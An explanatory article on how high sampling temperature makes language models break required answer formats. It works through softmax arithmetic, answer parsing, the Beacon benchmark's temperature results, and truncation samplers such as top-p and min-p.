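# How high sampling temperature makes language models lose their output format and stop following instructions

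## Sampling temperature and required answer formats

Sampling temperature controls how random a language model's output is. The model generates text piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a simple procedure then draws one at random. At low temperatures, the procedure mostly draws the most probable pieces. Higher temperatures make it draw unlikely pieces more often, so the wording varies more, and if the temperature is high enough, many models stop producing sentences at all.

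A malformed reply is a nuisance to a person reading a chat window, but it matters more when a program reads the output. Tests of language models, and much of the software that runs on them, require the answer in a fixed format, such as a single letter, and cannot use a reply without it. At high temperature, replies tend to lose both the required format and their coherence.

### From scores to tokens

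The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, put the size of a typical vocabulary at tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens. For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, from all the text so far. Logits can be negative and need not add up to one, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. Temperature (T) comes in at this point, because the softmax works on each logit divided by T:

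p_i = exp(l_i/T) / Σ_j exp(l_j/T)

Here l_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its probability. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

In a simple example, a prompt asks for one letter, A or B, and the model can choose from only three tokens: "A" with a logit of 4, "B" with 2 and "Well" with 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 62.99, gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At T = 0.5 the logits double to 8, 4 and 0, and at T = 2 they halve to 2, 1 and 0.

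| T | "A" | "B" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. "A" is nearly 3,000 times as probable as "Well" at T = 0.5, 55 times at T = 1 and about seven times at T = 2. To draw a token, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one token's probability, and picks a random point. If the point is 0.95, it falls on "A" at T = 0.5, on "B" at T = 1, and on "Well" at T = 2, which the prompt does not allow as an answer.

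As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software that offers the setting usually switches to greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy decoding differs slightly from the limit when two tokens tie for the top score. The limit splits the probability evenly between them, while greedy decoding picks one by a fixed rule.

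As temperature rises, the probabilities level out, and in the limit every token is equally likely. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that temperature never removes a token. Each one keeps some chance of selection unless a truncation sampler discards it before the draw. The many tokens with very low probability at a given step, called the tail, can therefore matter a great deal together. Suppose one sensible token has a logit of 15 and 50,000 others have a logit of 0. At T = 1 the others together hold 1.5% of the probability. At T = 1.5 they hold 69%, and at T = 2 almost 97%. Real logits are less uniform, but the example shows how a modest rise in T can shift most of the probability to tokens that are individually negligible.

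After each draw, the software appends the token to the text, and the model computes new logits from the longer text. A bad draw therefore affects everything that follows. If "Well" comes first, the most likely continuation is a conversational sentence, and the letter may come later or not at all. Generation ends when the software draws a special end-of-text token or the output reaches the user's token limit.

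### How a program reads an answer

The required format is the form of answer that the prompt specifies. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether models prefer flattery to sound advice, requires only the letter A or B. Other prompts let the model reason at length but require a fixed closing sentence, or require valid JSON, a notation for structured data.

A checking program usually looks for a pattern of characters, so it can miss an answer that a person would find in almost any wording. It may have a second, looser pattern to fall back on. For mathematics problems, the training toolkit XTuner offers a strict method, which accepts a number only after four hash signs, and a flexible method, which takes the last number it finds. The choice affects the score, and AWS lists strict and flexible matching as separate metrics in its documentation for GSM8K, a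 set of grade-school word problems.

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen freely downloadable models on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, and shows how some of the outputs end. One ends with the sentence the prompt asked for, "The final answer is 26", which the strict pattern matches. Another gives its final answer as 230 in bold. The strict pattern fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold, but the fallback extracts 230 as the last number, and the answer is graded correct. A third output, a legible multiple-choice answer sampled at a temperature of 0.7, ends with a sentence that gives option J in bold instead of in the parentheses the parser requires. Neither pattern matches, so the output is graded wrong even if J was the right option.

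An output can also lack an answer because it ran too long. La Rosa limited outputs to 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro, and an output cut off at the limit (a capped generation) may not have reached its closing sentence. Some outputs run that long because of noise and others because the model is long-winded, as with OLMo-3-7B, which hit the limit on 47% of its MMLU-Pro outputs at T = 0.7.

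An output counts as a valid answer if the checking program can read an answer from it in an accepted form, right or wrong. The share of outputs that fail this test varies widely by model and test. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports parsing failures on 47.4% of MMLU-Pro outputs from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, but on 5.2% of the same model's outputs on the easier ARC Easy test. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, the MMLU-Pro figure is 1.3%. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), which compares model performance in English and Bengali, uses its own measure of such failures, the Response Error Rate, which is the fraction of responses that do not begin with a valid answer option. A model with a high rate scores badly under exact matching even if it could answer the questions correctly.

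### Drift and noise

One GSM8K problem asks for the original price of a book that costs $19.50 after a 25% discount. The output that ends in 26 divides 19.50 by 0.75, states the original price and closes with the required sentence. A hypothetical looser output might open with a remark about bargain hunting, try a few prices until one fits, and close with the same sentence. The parser would still read 26 despite the much different tone.

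In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models a 100-question multiple-choice exam, with ten attempts at each question, at temperatures from 0 to 1.0. As temperature rose, the wording of repeated answers became less similar, but accuracy showed no statistically significant change for any model. They also tested one model, GPT-3.5, above 1.0, where its text rapidly became incoherent and its accuracy reached zero at around 1.6.

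One of La Rosa's samples shows such text. Answering a business question at T = 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B opens with a sensible plan to use "the gross profit method of inventory evaluation" and begins on step 1. It loses coherence midway and is producing phrases like "sediment conduit France called coaching" by the time it reaches the 1,024-token limit. Pandey and colleagues call the drift semantic sensitivity and this kind of collapse structural fragility.

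The same model produced the tidy answer of 26 at the same temperature, so a collapse at T = 1.3 was likely but not certain. The likelihood varied by task. About half of the model's GSM8K outputs reached the token limit, compared with 86% on MMLU-Pro, where the chains of reasoning are typically about twice as long.

### Splitting accuracy into two factors

An output can only count as correct if the program can read an answer from it. When the grader marks every unreadable output wrong, this identity follows:

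observed accuracy = share of valid answers × accuracy among valid answers

Suppose a model gives valid answers 90% of the time and is right in 80% of those. If invalid answers count as wrong, its observed accuracy is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. If a higher temperature halves the share of valid answers but the model is still right in 80% of them, accuracy falls to 0.45 × 0.80 = 36%. If instead the share of valid answers stays at 90% but the model is right half as often, accuracy falls to 0.90 × 0.40, which is also 36%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the higher temperature damaged the model's formatting or its reasoning.

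In La Rosa's tests of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 48% at T = 0.7 to 10% at T = 1.3, mostly because fewer outputs contained a valid answer. The share of valid answers, including those recovered by the fallback, fell from 81% to 19%, while accuracy among them fell only from about 59% to 53%. Under a stricter definition that accepts only the exact closing sentence, accuracy among valid answers rose from 60.5% to 78.9%. This rise is probably weak evidence about the effect of temperature, because only 19 of 150 outputs still had the sentence at T = 1.3. Greedy decoding also scored 78.9% on those 19 questions, so they seem to be easier than the full set.

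Accuracy among validly formatted outputs can also change independently of the validity rate, or in the opposite direction. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) compared small models that received a format instruction in the prompt with the same models under constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. With constrained decoding, validity rose from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy among valid outputs dropped from about 20% to 11%. The share of all outputs that were both valid and correct barely changed, from roughly 12% to 11%, so measuring only that share would miss both changes.

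Llama 2 7B, the weakest model in Renze and Guven's study, did no better than random guessing, partly because 39% of its answers had the wrong format. Another 36% had the right format but the wrong content, and the remaining 25% were correct. Among the 61% of answers that the program could read, about 41% were correct.

The split is accurate only if the parser is. Incoherent text usually contains a number somewhere, and on GSM8K the fallback reads that number as the model's answer. Llama-3.1-8B at T = 1.3 had no parsing failures on GSM8K, although 51% of its outputs ran to the token limit. The identity would therefore attribute the model's whole drop in accuracy, from 77% to 47%, to wrong answers. The strict pattern gives a more believable breakdown, in which 45% of the outputs contain the closing sentence and 98.5% of those are correct.

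Some evaluations exclude unreadable outputs and report accuracy only among valid answers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) does this. In a hand-checked sample of 500 responses, its parser failed on 1.3%, mostly because the output gave contradictory answers or buried the answer in thousands of tokens, so the exclusion hardly affects the result. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro at T = 1.3, the same policy would raise the reported accuracy from 10% to about 53%.

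### Three views of the failure

Researchers explain the loss of the required format in three ways. Pandey and colleagues describe it as a compliance failure, in which the model no longer follows the prompt's instruction to answer A or B. A second explanation is that high temperature makes the model select unlikely tokens. In Aboulalaâ's account, a single such token can derail everything that follows because the model conditions on it. Grover (2026), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, concludes that instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests, is the main factor in how well it withstands high temperature.

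## The view that collapse is a failure to follow instructions

The term "compliance failure" comes from a short test in an appendix to the Beacon paper. Pandey and colleagues ran their benchmark, which measures sycophancy (a preference for flattery), at three temperatures to see whether the results were stable. They used the term to explain why two of the three models lost accuracy at the highest temperature, one of them drastically.

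### The temperature test in Beacon

Each Beacon item contains a user's message and two possible replies. In one item, a manager asks whether to give a positive review to a colleague who missed deadlines while going through a divorce. One reply praises the manager's empathy and recommends the positive review. The other recommends giving honest feedback and offering support separately. The model being tested picks the reply with the stronger reasoning. Human annotators have already chosen between the same two replies, and A/B accuracy is the share of items on which the model agrees with them.

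The benchmark has 420 items, but the model evaluations use only 75, most of them difficult. In 38 of the 75, annotators gave the two replies similar scores for critical thinking. The main evaluation covered twelve models at T = 0.1. After each miss, the same model received a second prompt to classify its error as one of four kinds of sycophancy: emotional framing (reassurance in place of analysis), fluency bias (a preference for polished prose), hedged sycophancy (avoiding a clear position) and tone penalty (a preference for politeness over directness).

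Appendix E repeats the evaluation at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B IT and Mixtral 8×7B Instruct, with all other settings fixed.

| A/B accuracy | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.00% | 94.67% | 81.33% |
| Mixtral 8×7B Instruct | 96.00% | 96.00% | 96.00% |
| Gemma 2 27B IT | 93.33% | 92.00% | 18.67% |

Pandey and colleagues distinguish two kinds of instability in these results. The first, semantic sensitivity, appears at moderate temperatures, when the style and tone of the replies shift but their structure holds. The second, structural fragility, appears at high temperatures, when the replies stop following the prompt and nobody can interpret them.

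The test offers little evidence of semantic sensitivity. A one-letter answer has no style or tone, so drift could only show up in the kinds of sycophancy that the second call reports, and those reports cover very few misses. Between T = 0.5 and T = 1.0, GPT-4o went from three misses to four and Gemma from five to six, while Mixtral stayed at three. Differences this small could easily be chance, since GPT-4o had more misses, five, at T = 0.1 in the main evaluation. Renze and Guven's finding that wording diverges while accuracy holds steady is better evidence for this kind of drift.

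### The case for calling it a compliance failure

The prompt's system message tells the model that it must choose "A" or "B" and respond with only that letter, and the user message repeats the rule. A string of garbled words breaks this instruction as clearly as a polite refusal to choose would, and neither gives the user an answer. Pandey and colleagues count replies in the wrong format as disagreements with the annotators, so a missing choice lowers accuracy as much as a wrong one.

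Gemma's score at T = 2.0 also suggests that some of its responses contained no choice. Tossing a coin for each of the 75 items would give an average of 37.5 correct answers, but Gemma had only 14. The probability of getting 14 or fewer by coin toss is less than one in ten million.

A model could also score below 50% by consistently choosing the flattering reply, but a higher temperature should not cause such a reversal, because temperature never changes which of the two letters is more probable. Gemma chose the right letter on 69 items at T = 1.0. The right letter was presumably the more probable one on nearly all of those items, so at T = 2.0 Gemma should still have picked it at least half the time when it picked a letter at all.

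If Gemma was right in half of its valid answers, its 14 correct letters would come with about 14 wrong ones, and the other 47 or so replies would have no valid answer. If it was right more often, even more replies would have no valid answer.

Other models in La Rosa's study lost answers the way Llama-3.1-8B did. Six of the thirteen were fragile at high temperature, and between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 the share of their MMLU-Pro outputs that hit the token limit or had no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points.

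### Inconsistencies in the results

The appendix's text doesn't match its table for GPT-4o. Pandey and colleagues write that at T = 2.0 the accuracy of both GPT-4o and Gemma fell "well below 50%" and that the models' responses became unstructured and incoherent. In the table, only Gemma's accuracy is below 50%, and GPT-4o's is 81.33%. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and the May 2026 revision contains both the sentence and the table.

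The paper reports only percentages, but with 75 items these convert to whole-number counts, which are given below for T = 2.0.

| Count at T = 2.0 | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 27B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61 | 14 |
| Missed | 14 | 61 |
| – emotional framing | 2 | 2 |
| – fluency bias | 1 | 0 |
| – hedged sycophancy | 2 | 8 |
| – tone penalty | 9 | 22 |
| – no class | 0 | 29 |

GPT-4o's four classes add up to 14 misses, and so does a separate breakdown by topic, so the mistake is probably in the sentence and not in the table.

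If the table is right, GPT-4o may not have broken the format. Doubling the temperature halves the gap between two logits, so the odds between "A" and "B" at T = 2.0 are the square root of the odds at T = 1.0. At T = 1.0, GPT-4o was right 71 times and wrong four times, or odds of about 18 to 1. If every item had those odds, they would fall to about 4.2 to 1 at T = 2.0, giving an accuracy of 81%, almost exactly the observed figure.

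The close match is partly luck, because the items are not equally hard. The same calculation predicts 99.7% at T = 0.5, but GPT-4o scored 96%. Still, the calculation shows that noisier choices between two valid letters could account for GPT-4o's whole drop. For Gemma, it predicts 77% at T = 2.0, so noisier choices cannot explain the actual score of 18.67%.

The sycophancy classes do not show how many answers were valid. The second call gives the model its incorrect response and the one the annotators preferred, and prompts it to name the main failure mode. A garbled reply could therefore receive a label such as "tone penalty" even though it expressed no preference.

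This probably happened with Gemma. If all 32 of its classified misses were real choices of the wrong letter, it was right in only 14 of at least 46 valid answers, or 30% at most. Guessing by coin flip would score that low less than 1% of the time. The 29 unclassified misses are also ambiguous, because the replies may have contained no letter or the second call, whose temperature Appendix E does not specify, may itself have returned noise. The paper does not give a count of valid answers, which would resolve the question.

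### Mixtral's unchanged score

Pandey and colleagues suggest that Mixtral kept its 96% because of instruction tuning, which "encourages strict adherence to prompt formats", together with its architecture and possible limits on how it was sampled.

Instruction tuning cannot explain the difference between these three models, because all of them had it. The "IT" in Gemma's name stands for "instruction-tuned", and OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a chat model to follow requests. Comparisons that include models without this training are better evidence of its effect.

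Mixtral does not follow formats especially strictly either. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover asked models to output only a number. Mixtral did so in 58.8% of its outputs under greedy decoding and 56.7% at T = 1.0, so its compliance barely changed between these temperatures, as in Beacon. When it failed, it usually added text around the number. Qwen 2.5-3B, a much smaller instruction-tuned model, complied every time.

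Mixtral's architecture is also a weak explanation. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only some of its sub-networks. Pandey and colleagues also classify GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 as mixture-of-experts models. These three had the lowest scores in the main evaluation, and all of them had trouble with the format even at T = 0.1.

The remaining possibility is that Mixtral never actually ran at temperature 2.0. The paper's acknowledgements mention credits for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies that host the models. According to its *Parameters* page, OpenRouter accepts temperatures from 0 to 2, but users should check which parameters each provider supports.

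Providers sometimes change the temperature a user requests. Mistral's *Changelog* records that in November 2024 the company began multiplying the temperature of three of its models by 0.43 on its own service, so a request for 2.0 would run at 0.86. According to the same log, the service silently ignored unsupported parameters until January 2024. However, Mixtral was not one of the three rescaled models, and the Beacon paper does not identify the provider that ran it. In any case, a temperature of 2.0 is far above the range of 0.0 to 0.7 that Mistral's *Chat Endpoints* documentation recommends.

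The score itself is somewhat suspicious. Suppose that on each of the 72 items it got right, Mixtral gave the correct letter a probability of 99% at T = 1.0. At T = 2.0 that probability would fall to 91%, and the model would switch to the wrong letter on six or seven of them on average. For the average to be less than one, the probability at T = 1.0 would have to be about 99.99%, on a set of items chosen for their difficulty. The model would also have to give almost no probability to the thousands of other tokens. Instruction-tuned models can produce probabilities that extreme, so the result is possible, but a lower actual temperature or a hidden truncation sampler would explain it just as well. Mixtral's weights are public, so anyone could rerun the test on their own hardware and control the sampling directly.

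### Format failures at low temperature

Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 scored 0% in Beacon's main evaluation. Pandey and colleagues later wrote a corrective prompt for each model, and in the prompts for these two they noted "100% format failure" in the earlier runs. The prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro required a single character and ruled out sentences and explanations. Both models still scored 0%. GPT-OSS 120B received a similar prompt and improved only from 12 correct answers to 17.

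Sampling improbable tokens is unlikely to cause these failures. A token that is a tenth as probable as the top token at T = 1.0 is only one ten-billionth as probable at T = 0.1. The sampler therefore picks the top token almost every time, and the output is close to that of greedy decoding. If that output is a paragraph when the prompt asks for a letter, the cause is in the model or in how the test was set up.

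Newer models have similar problems. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the prompt asked for a single integer with no other text, and 8.6% of 45,287 responses broke this rule. More than half of those responses reached the output limit without giving a final answer, which the paper attributes to reasoning that never ended. Others put the number inside a code block or added conversational text.

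*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, when asked for a direct answer, usually gave it without the box that the prompt required, which a strict parser cannot read. In one test condition, 20% of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017's replies contained the box with no answer in it.

"Failure to follow instructions" describes many of these cases better than it describes Gemma's collapse. A model that leaves out the box produces a coherent reply that ignores part of the request, and a clearer prompt or further training might fix the omission. Noise at T = 2.0 has a different cause and needs a different remedy. La Rosa had a language model sort 152 outputs into categories that separate coherent answers in the wrong format from degenerate text, while Beacon's accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two.

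### Whether a random draw can be disobedience

One objection to the word "compliance" is that the model only computes the logits, while separate software applies the temperature and draws a token. If the model gives "A" the highest logit and the software draws a fragment of an unrelated word, it seems odd to say the model disobeyed.

An experiment in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) supports this objection. It used Qwen3.5-9B as a coding agent, which has to issue well-formed commands to repair software faults, and changed only the rule for drawing tokens. At T = 2, the agent fixed none of 100 faults with top-p, a common truncation sampler, because its commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. With top-nσ, a stricter sampler, it fixed 51. The model was therefore able to follow the format, and the failure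 under top-p came from how its tokens were drawn.

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence and performance in such cases. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material but fails an exam because of anxiety has the competence but performs badly. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often forget that language models can fail in this way too, and treat every failure as proof that an ability is missing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point and lists output constraints among the factors that can hide an ability.

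*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes looking for a model's competence in its probabilities and for its performance in its response to a prompt. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, give a way to measure the two separately. "Model choice" is the answer that the software draws. "Model belief", which they use only as a convenient label, is the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers at that point, rescaled to add up to one.

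In the earlier example of a model choosing between "A", "B" and "Well", the belief is 0.88 for "A" and 0.12 for "B", with "Well" excluded. These figures come from the logits before temperature scaling, so a high temperature would not affect them as long as the letter is the first token of the reply. Applying the method to Beacon would show which reply Gemma favoured on every item, including those where its output was noise.

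Some models respond differently to words that their own processing did not produce. In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply. When asked about the word in the next turn, the model described it as an accident. If the researchers also altered the model's earlier internal activity to represent "bread", the model accepted the word as intended. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The experiment did not involve high temperatures, but a stray token from the tail is like an inserted word because neither is what the model was most likely to write.

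Defenders of the term can reply that compliance is a property of the output. A user sends a request to a whole system, which includes the model, the sampler and the settings, and the system either returns a letter or does not. On this view, a system that does not return one has failed to comply, even if the model was capable of doing so. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, uses "compliance" in this sense. Its category of "response-compliance failures" includes hedged answers, unreadable answers and answers cut off at the output limit, and it is separate from failures of reasoning.

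The objection also separates the model from the draw too sharply, because the model's logits determine how much harm a given temperature does. In the earlier example, which has one sensible token and 50,000 others with a logit of 0, the sensible token needs a logit of about 15 at T = 1 and about 31 at T = 2 to keep 99% of the probability. A model that gives the right token a large enough lead will keep to the format at temperatures where another model fails, even though neither controls the draw.

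"Compliance failure" is therefore a fair description of most of Gemma's replies at T = 2.0, but it does not explain them. The term is misleading if it suggests that the model needed a firmer instruction, because Gemma gave the correct letter on 69 of the 75 items under the same prompt at T = 1.0.

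## The view that collapse comes from sampling improbable tokens

In Beacon, Gemma went from sound answers to collapse when only the temperature changed. The second view is that the collapse comes from improbable tokens, which a higher temperature makes more likely. This idea predates Beacon and comes from research on why language models wrote poor stories and news articles.

### The unreliable tail

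In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) generate 5,000 passages by continuing the openings of web documents. With plain sampling at T = 1, the text was often incoherent and had little to do with the opening. One continuation of a story about stranded whales describes a mass migration of "umidauda", a word the model made up. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together receive more probability than they should.

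Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why the tail gets too much probability. In training, the model's penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so it is safer for the model to give every word a little probability, including words that could not sensibly follow. Hewitt and colleagues write the result as a mixture:

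P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × Q

The mixture combines P_true, the true distribution of the next word, with Q, a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. P_true has weight λ, which is close to 1. If Q has a weight of 1% and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, an impossible word gets a probability of about 0.00002%. Every other impossible word gets about the same probability, so the figure carries almost no information about the word itself. Hewitt and colleagues call the mixture an idealised assumption, but it gives truncation a clear purpose, which is to remove words whose probability comes only from Q.

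*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) identifies another source of error, the softmax bottleneck. A model computes its tens of thousands of logits from an internal vector with far fewer numbers, so it cannot set each logit independently. The paper proves that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero.

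The tail account predicts that a model fails when its improbable tokens, after temperature scaling, have enough total probability to disrupt the output. The temperature at which this happens can differ between models. GPT-2 began to lose coherence at T = 1, where current chat models usually stay coherent.

### A toy calculation

Suppose that at every step one good token has a logit 20 units above those of 128,000 others, about the number of tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. At T = 1, each of the others is about one 485-millionth as likely as the good token. At T = 2, each is one 22,000th as likely, and there are 128,000 of them. The chance q of drawing any tail token is

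q = 128,000 × exp(−20/T) / (1 + 128,000 × exp(−20/T))

and the chance of writing n tokens without a tail draw is (1 − q)^n.

| T | Tail draw at one step | No tail draw in 200 tokens | No tail draw in 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.026% | 95% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 0.16% | 72% | 52% |
| 1.2 | 0.73% | 23% | 5% |
| 1.3 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 1.5 | 17% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2.0 | 85% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

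Longer outputs are much less likely to avoid the tail. At T = 1.3, a one-token answer avoids it 97% of the time, but a 400-token chain of reasoning does so only about once in 37,000 attempts. A one-token answer still succeeds 83% of the time at T = 1.5 and doesn't fail more often than not until T = 2. A test such as Beacon, which requires a single letter, should therefore tolerate higher temperatures than a test that lets the model reason first.

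Real models show the same pattern. La Rosa raised the temperature to 2.0 for three models and looked for the collapse temperature, the first tested temperature at which accuracy fell below half its value at 0.7. All three models collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro, where the median output at T = 0.7 was 398 tokens, than on GSM8K, where it was 212.

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) report an even larger difference in *Turning Up the Heat*, which introduced the min-p sampler. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that need only a short final answer.

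| Accuracy with plain sampling | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (short answer) | 30.4% | 23.0% | 6.9% |
| GSM8K (written reasoning) | 75.2% | 10.4% | 0.0% |

GPQA questions have four options, so a model that picks a letter at random scores 25%. The score of 23.0% at T = 1.5 suggests that most replies still contained a letter, and the score of 6.9% at T = 2.0 suggests that most did not. GSM8K was already close to zero at T = 1.5. The toy calculation predicts this order of failure, although the two tests differ in more than length.

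The toy model counts every token but one as a mistake, while ordinary prose often has several good continuations. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model at T = 1 assigns 70.3% to "was", 9.5% to "lasted" and 6.2% to "between" after "The battle that ensued", and any of them would do. The toy model also leaves out a model's ability to recover from an odd word and finish the sentence sensibly.

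Both omissions make the toy model too pessimistic, but its fixed gap of 20 can make it either too pessimistic or too optimistic, because a language model's confidence varies from step to step. In a sentence that defines a rainbow by the refraction of "light", that word has a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3, although hardly anything else fits. Steps like this one, where only one token will do, are the dangerous ones, and they are common in arithmetic and required formats.

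### How one bad token leads to more

The toy model also treats each draw as independent, but in a real language model a stray token becomes part of the context for the next prediction.

A small drop in the model's confidence can make another tail draw much more likely. Suppose a stray token cuts the good token's lead at the next step from 20 logit units to 15. At T = 1, the chance of another tail draw rises from 0.026% to 3.8%, so the text will probably recover. At T = 1.3, it rises from 2.6% to 56%, so a second stray token is more likely than not, and it may reduce the lead further.

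Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting phrases in its training text. Without smoothing, its output was locally coherent. When they smoothed it by mixing in a uniform distribution, the text turned to nonsense as soon as the model sampled a word that had never followed the previous four in training. The new context had no counts either, so the model could only sample from the uniform distribution. Modern models can generalise to phrases they have never seen, so this is an extreme case of the effect.

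For GPT-2, the evidence is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while the model's own output had 22.73 at T = 1 and 10.25 at T = 0.9. If GPT-2's predictions were as confident on its own text as on human text, its output at T = 1 should have roughly the same perplexity as human text, because sampling at T = 1 draws each token with the probability the model assigns it. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that the model is "confusing itself" by drawing unlikely tokens that make a poor context for later ones.

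They also found a feedback loop that doesn't involve the tail. Each time a phrase is repeated, the model becomes more likely to repeat it again. 74% of passages from greedy decoding ended in such a loop, compared with 0.2% of those from plain sampling.

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) provides more indirect evidence. The researchers prompted models to list 25 facts on topics with at most 15 correct answers. The models usually began with correct facts, then invented some, and finally repeated themselves. Biographies of obscure people also became more repetitive as they grew longer, though more slowly with stronger models. But the researchers mostly used greedy decoding, which never samples from the tail, and later items on a list are harder anyway. Their results show that long outputs can degrade without any random errors, so length alone may cause some of the damage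 that the tail account attributes to temperature. A more direct test would insert a random token into a sound answer and measure how the probabilities of the next tokens change.

Feedback also helps explain why collapsed outputs run on. The end-of-text token is likely only where the text seems complete, and noise never does. If all 128,000 tokens were equally likely, the chance of drawing the end token at least once in 1,024 steps would be 0.8%. This is consistent with Llama-3.1-8B's results on MMLU-Pro at T = 1.3, where 86% of outputs hit the token limit. In a creative-writing test by Nguyen and colleagues, stories sampled at T = 1.5 with top-p at 0.9 were on average more than three times as long as those sampled with min-p at 0.1. A judging model rated the top-p stories better than a standard baseline only 2% of the time.

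Hewitt and colleagues cite a finding that truncation can also leave some probability on infinitely long sequences. This can happen if the sampler discards the end token at every step.

### Four rules for removing the tail

A truncation sampler keeps a set of tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens to sum to one. Constrained decoding also removes tokens before sampling, but it uses a grammar, rather than probability, to decide which ones to remove.

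To compare the rules, suppose a prompt asks for A, B or C and the vocabulary has only seven tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 6 | 83.4% | 54.9% |
| "B" | 4 | 11.3% | 20.2% |
| "C" | 3 | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| "Well" | 1 | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| three word fragments, each | 0 | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The next table applies each rule after temperature scaling. The settings suit the example and are not recommendations.

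| Sampler | Tokens it keeps | Setting | Kept at T = 1 | Kept at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | the k most probable | k = 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Top-p | the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches p | p = 0.9 | A, B | A, B, C, Well |
| Min-p | those with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability | 0.1 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Top-nσ | those whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest logit | n = 1 | A, B | A, B |

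At T = 1, "A" and "B" hold 94.7% of the probability, so top-p keeps only those two. At T = 2, the three letters hold only 87.3%, so top-p also keeps "Well", which has a 4.9% chance after rescaling. Min-p's cutoff is a tenth of the top probability, which is 8.3% at T = 1 and 5.5% at T = 2, so "C" passes at T = 2 but "Well" doesn't. The seven logits have a standard deviation of 2.2, and top-nσ's cutoff of 3.8 excludes "C". Dividing the logits by T also divides their standard deviation by T, so the same tokens pass top-nσ at any temperature.

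The difference between top-p and min-p is much larger with a realistic vocabulary. In the toy with 128,000 tail tokens, the good token has 97.4% of the probability at T = 1.3, so top-p at 0.9 removes the entire tail. At T = 1.5, the good token has 82.8%, so top-p keeps about 53,000 tail tokens to reach 90%, and the chance of drawing one of them is 8% at every step. At T = 2, that chance is 84%, almost as high as without truncation. Min-p compares each token with the most probable token, so the number of tail tokens doesn't matter. At a setting of 0.1, it would exclude the toy's tail up to a temperature of about 8.7.

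Llama 3.1 8B's results on GSM8K follow this pattern. At T = 1.5, Nguyen and colleagues report an accuracy of 10.4% with plain sampling, 32.5% with top-p at 0.95, 48.4% with top-p at 0.9 and 67.3% with min-p at 0.05. At T = 2, both top-p settings scored less than 0.1% and min-p scored 32.2%. The amount of accuracy that truncation restores varies by model.

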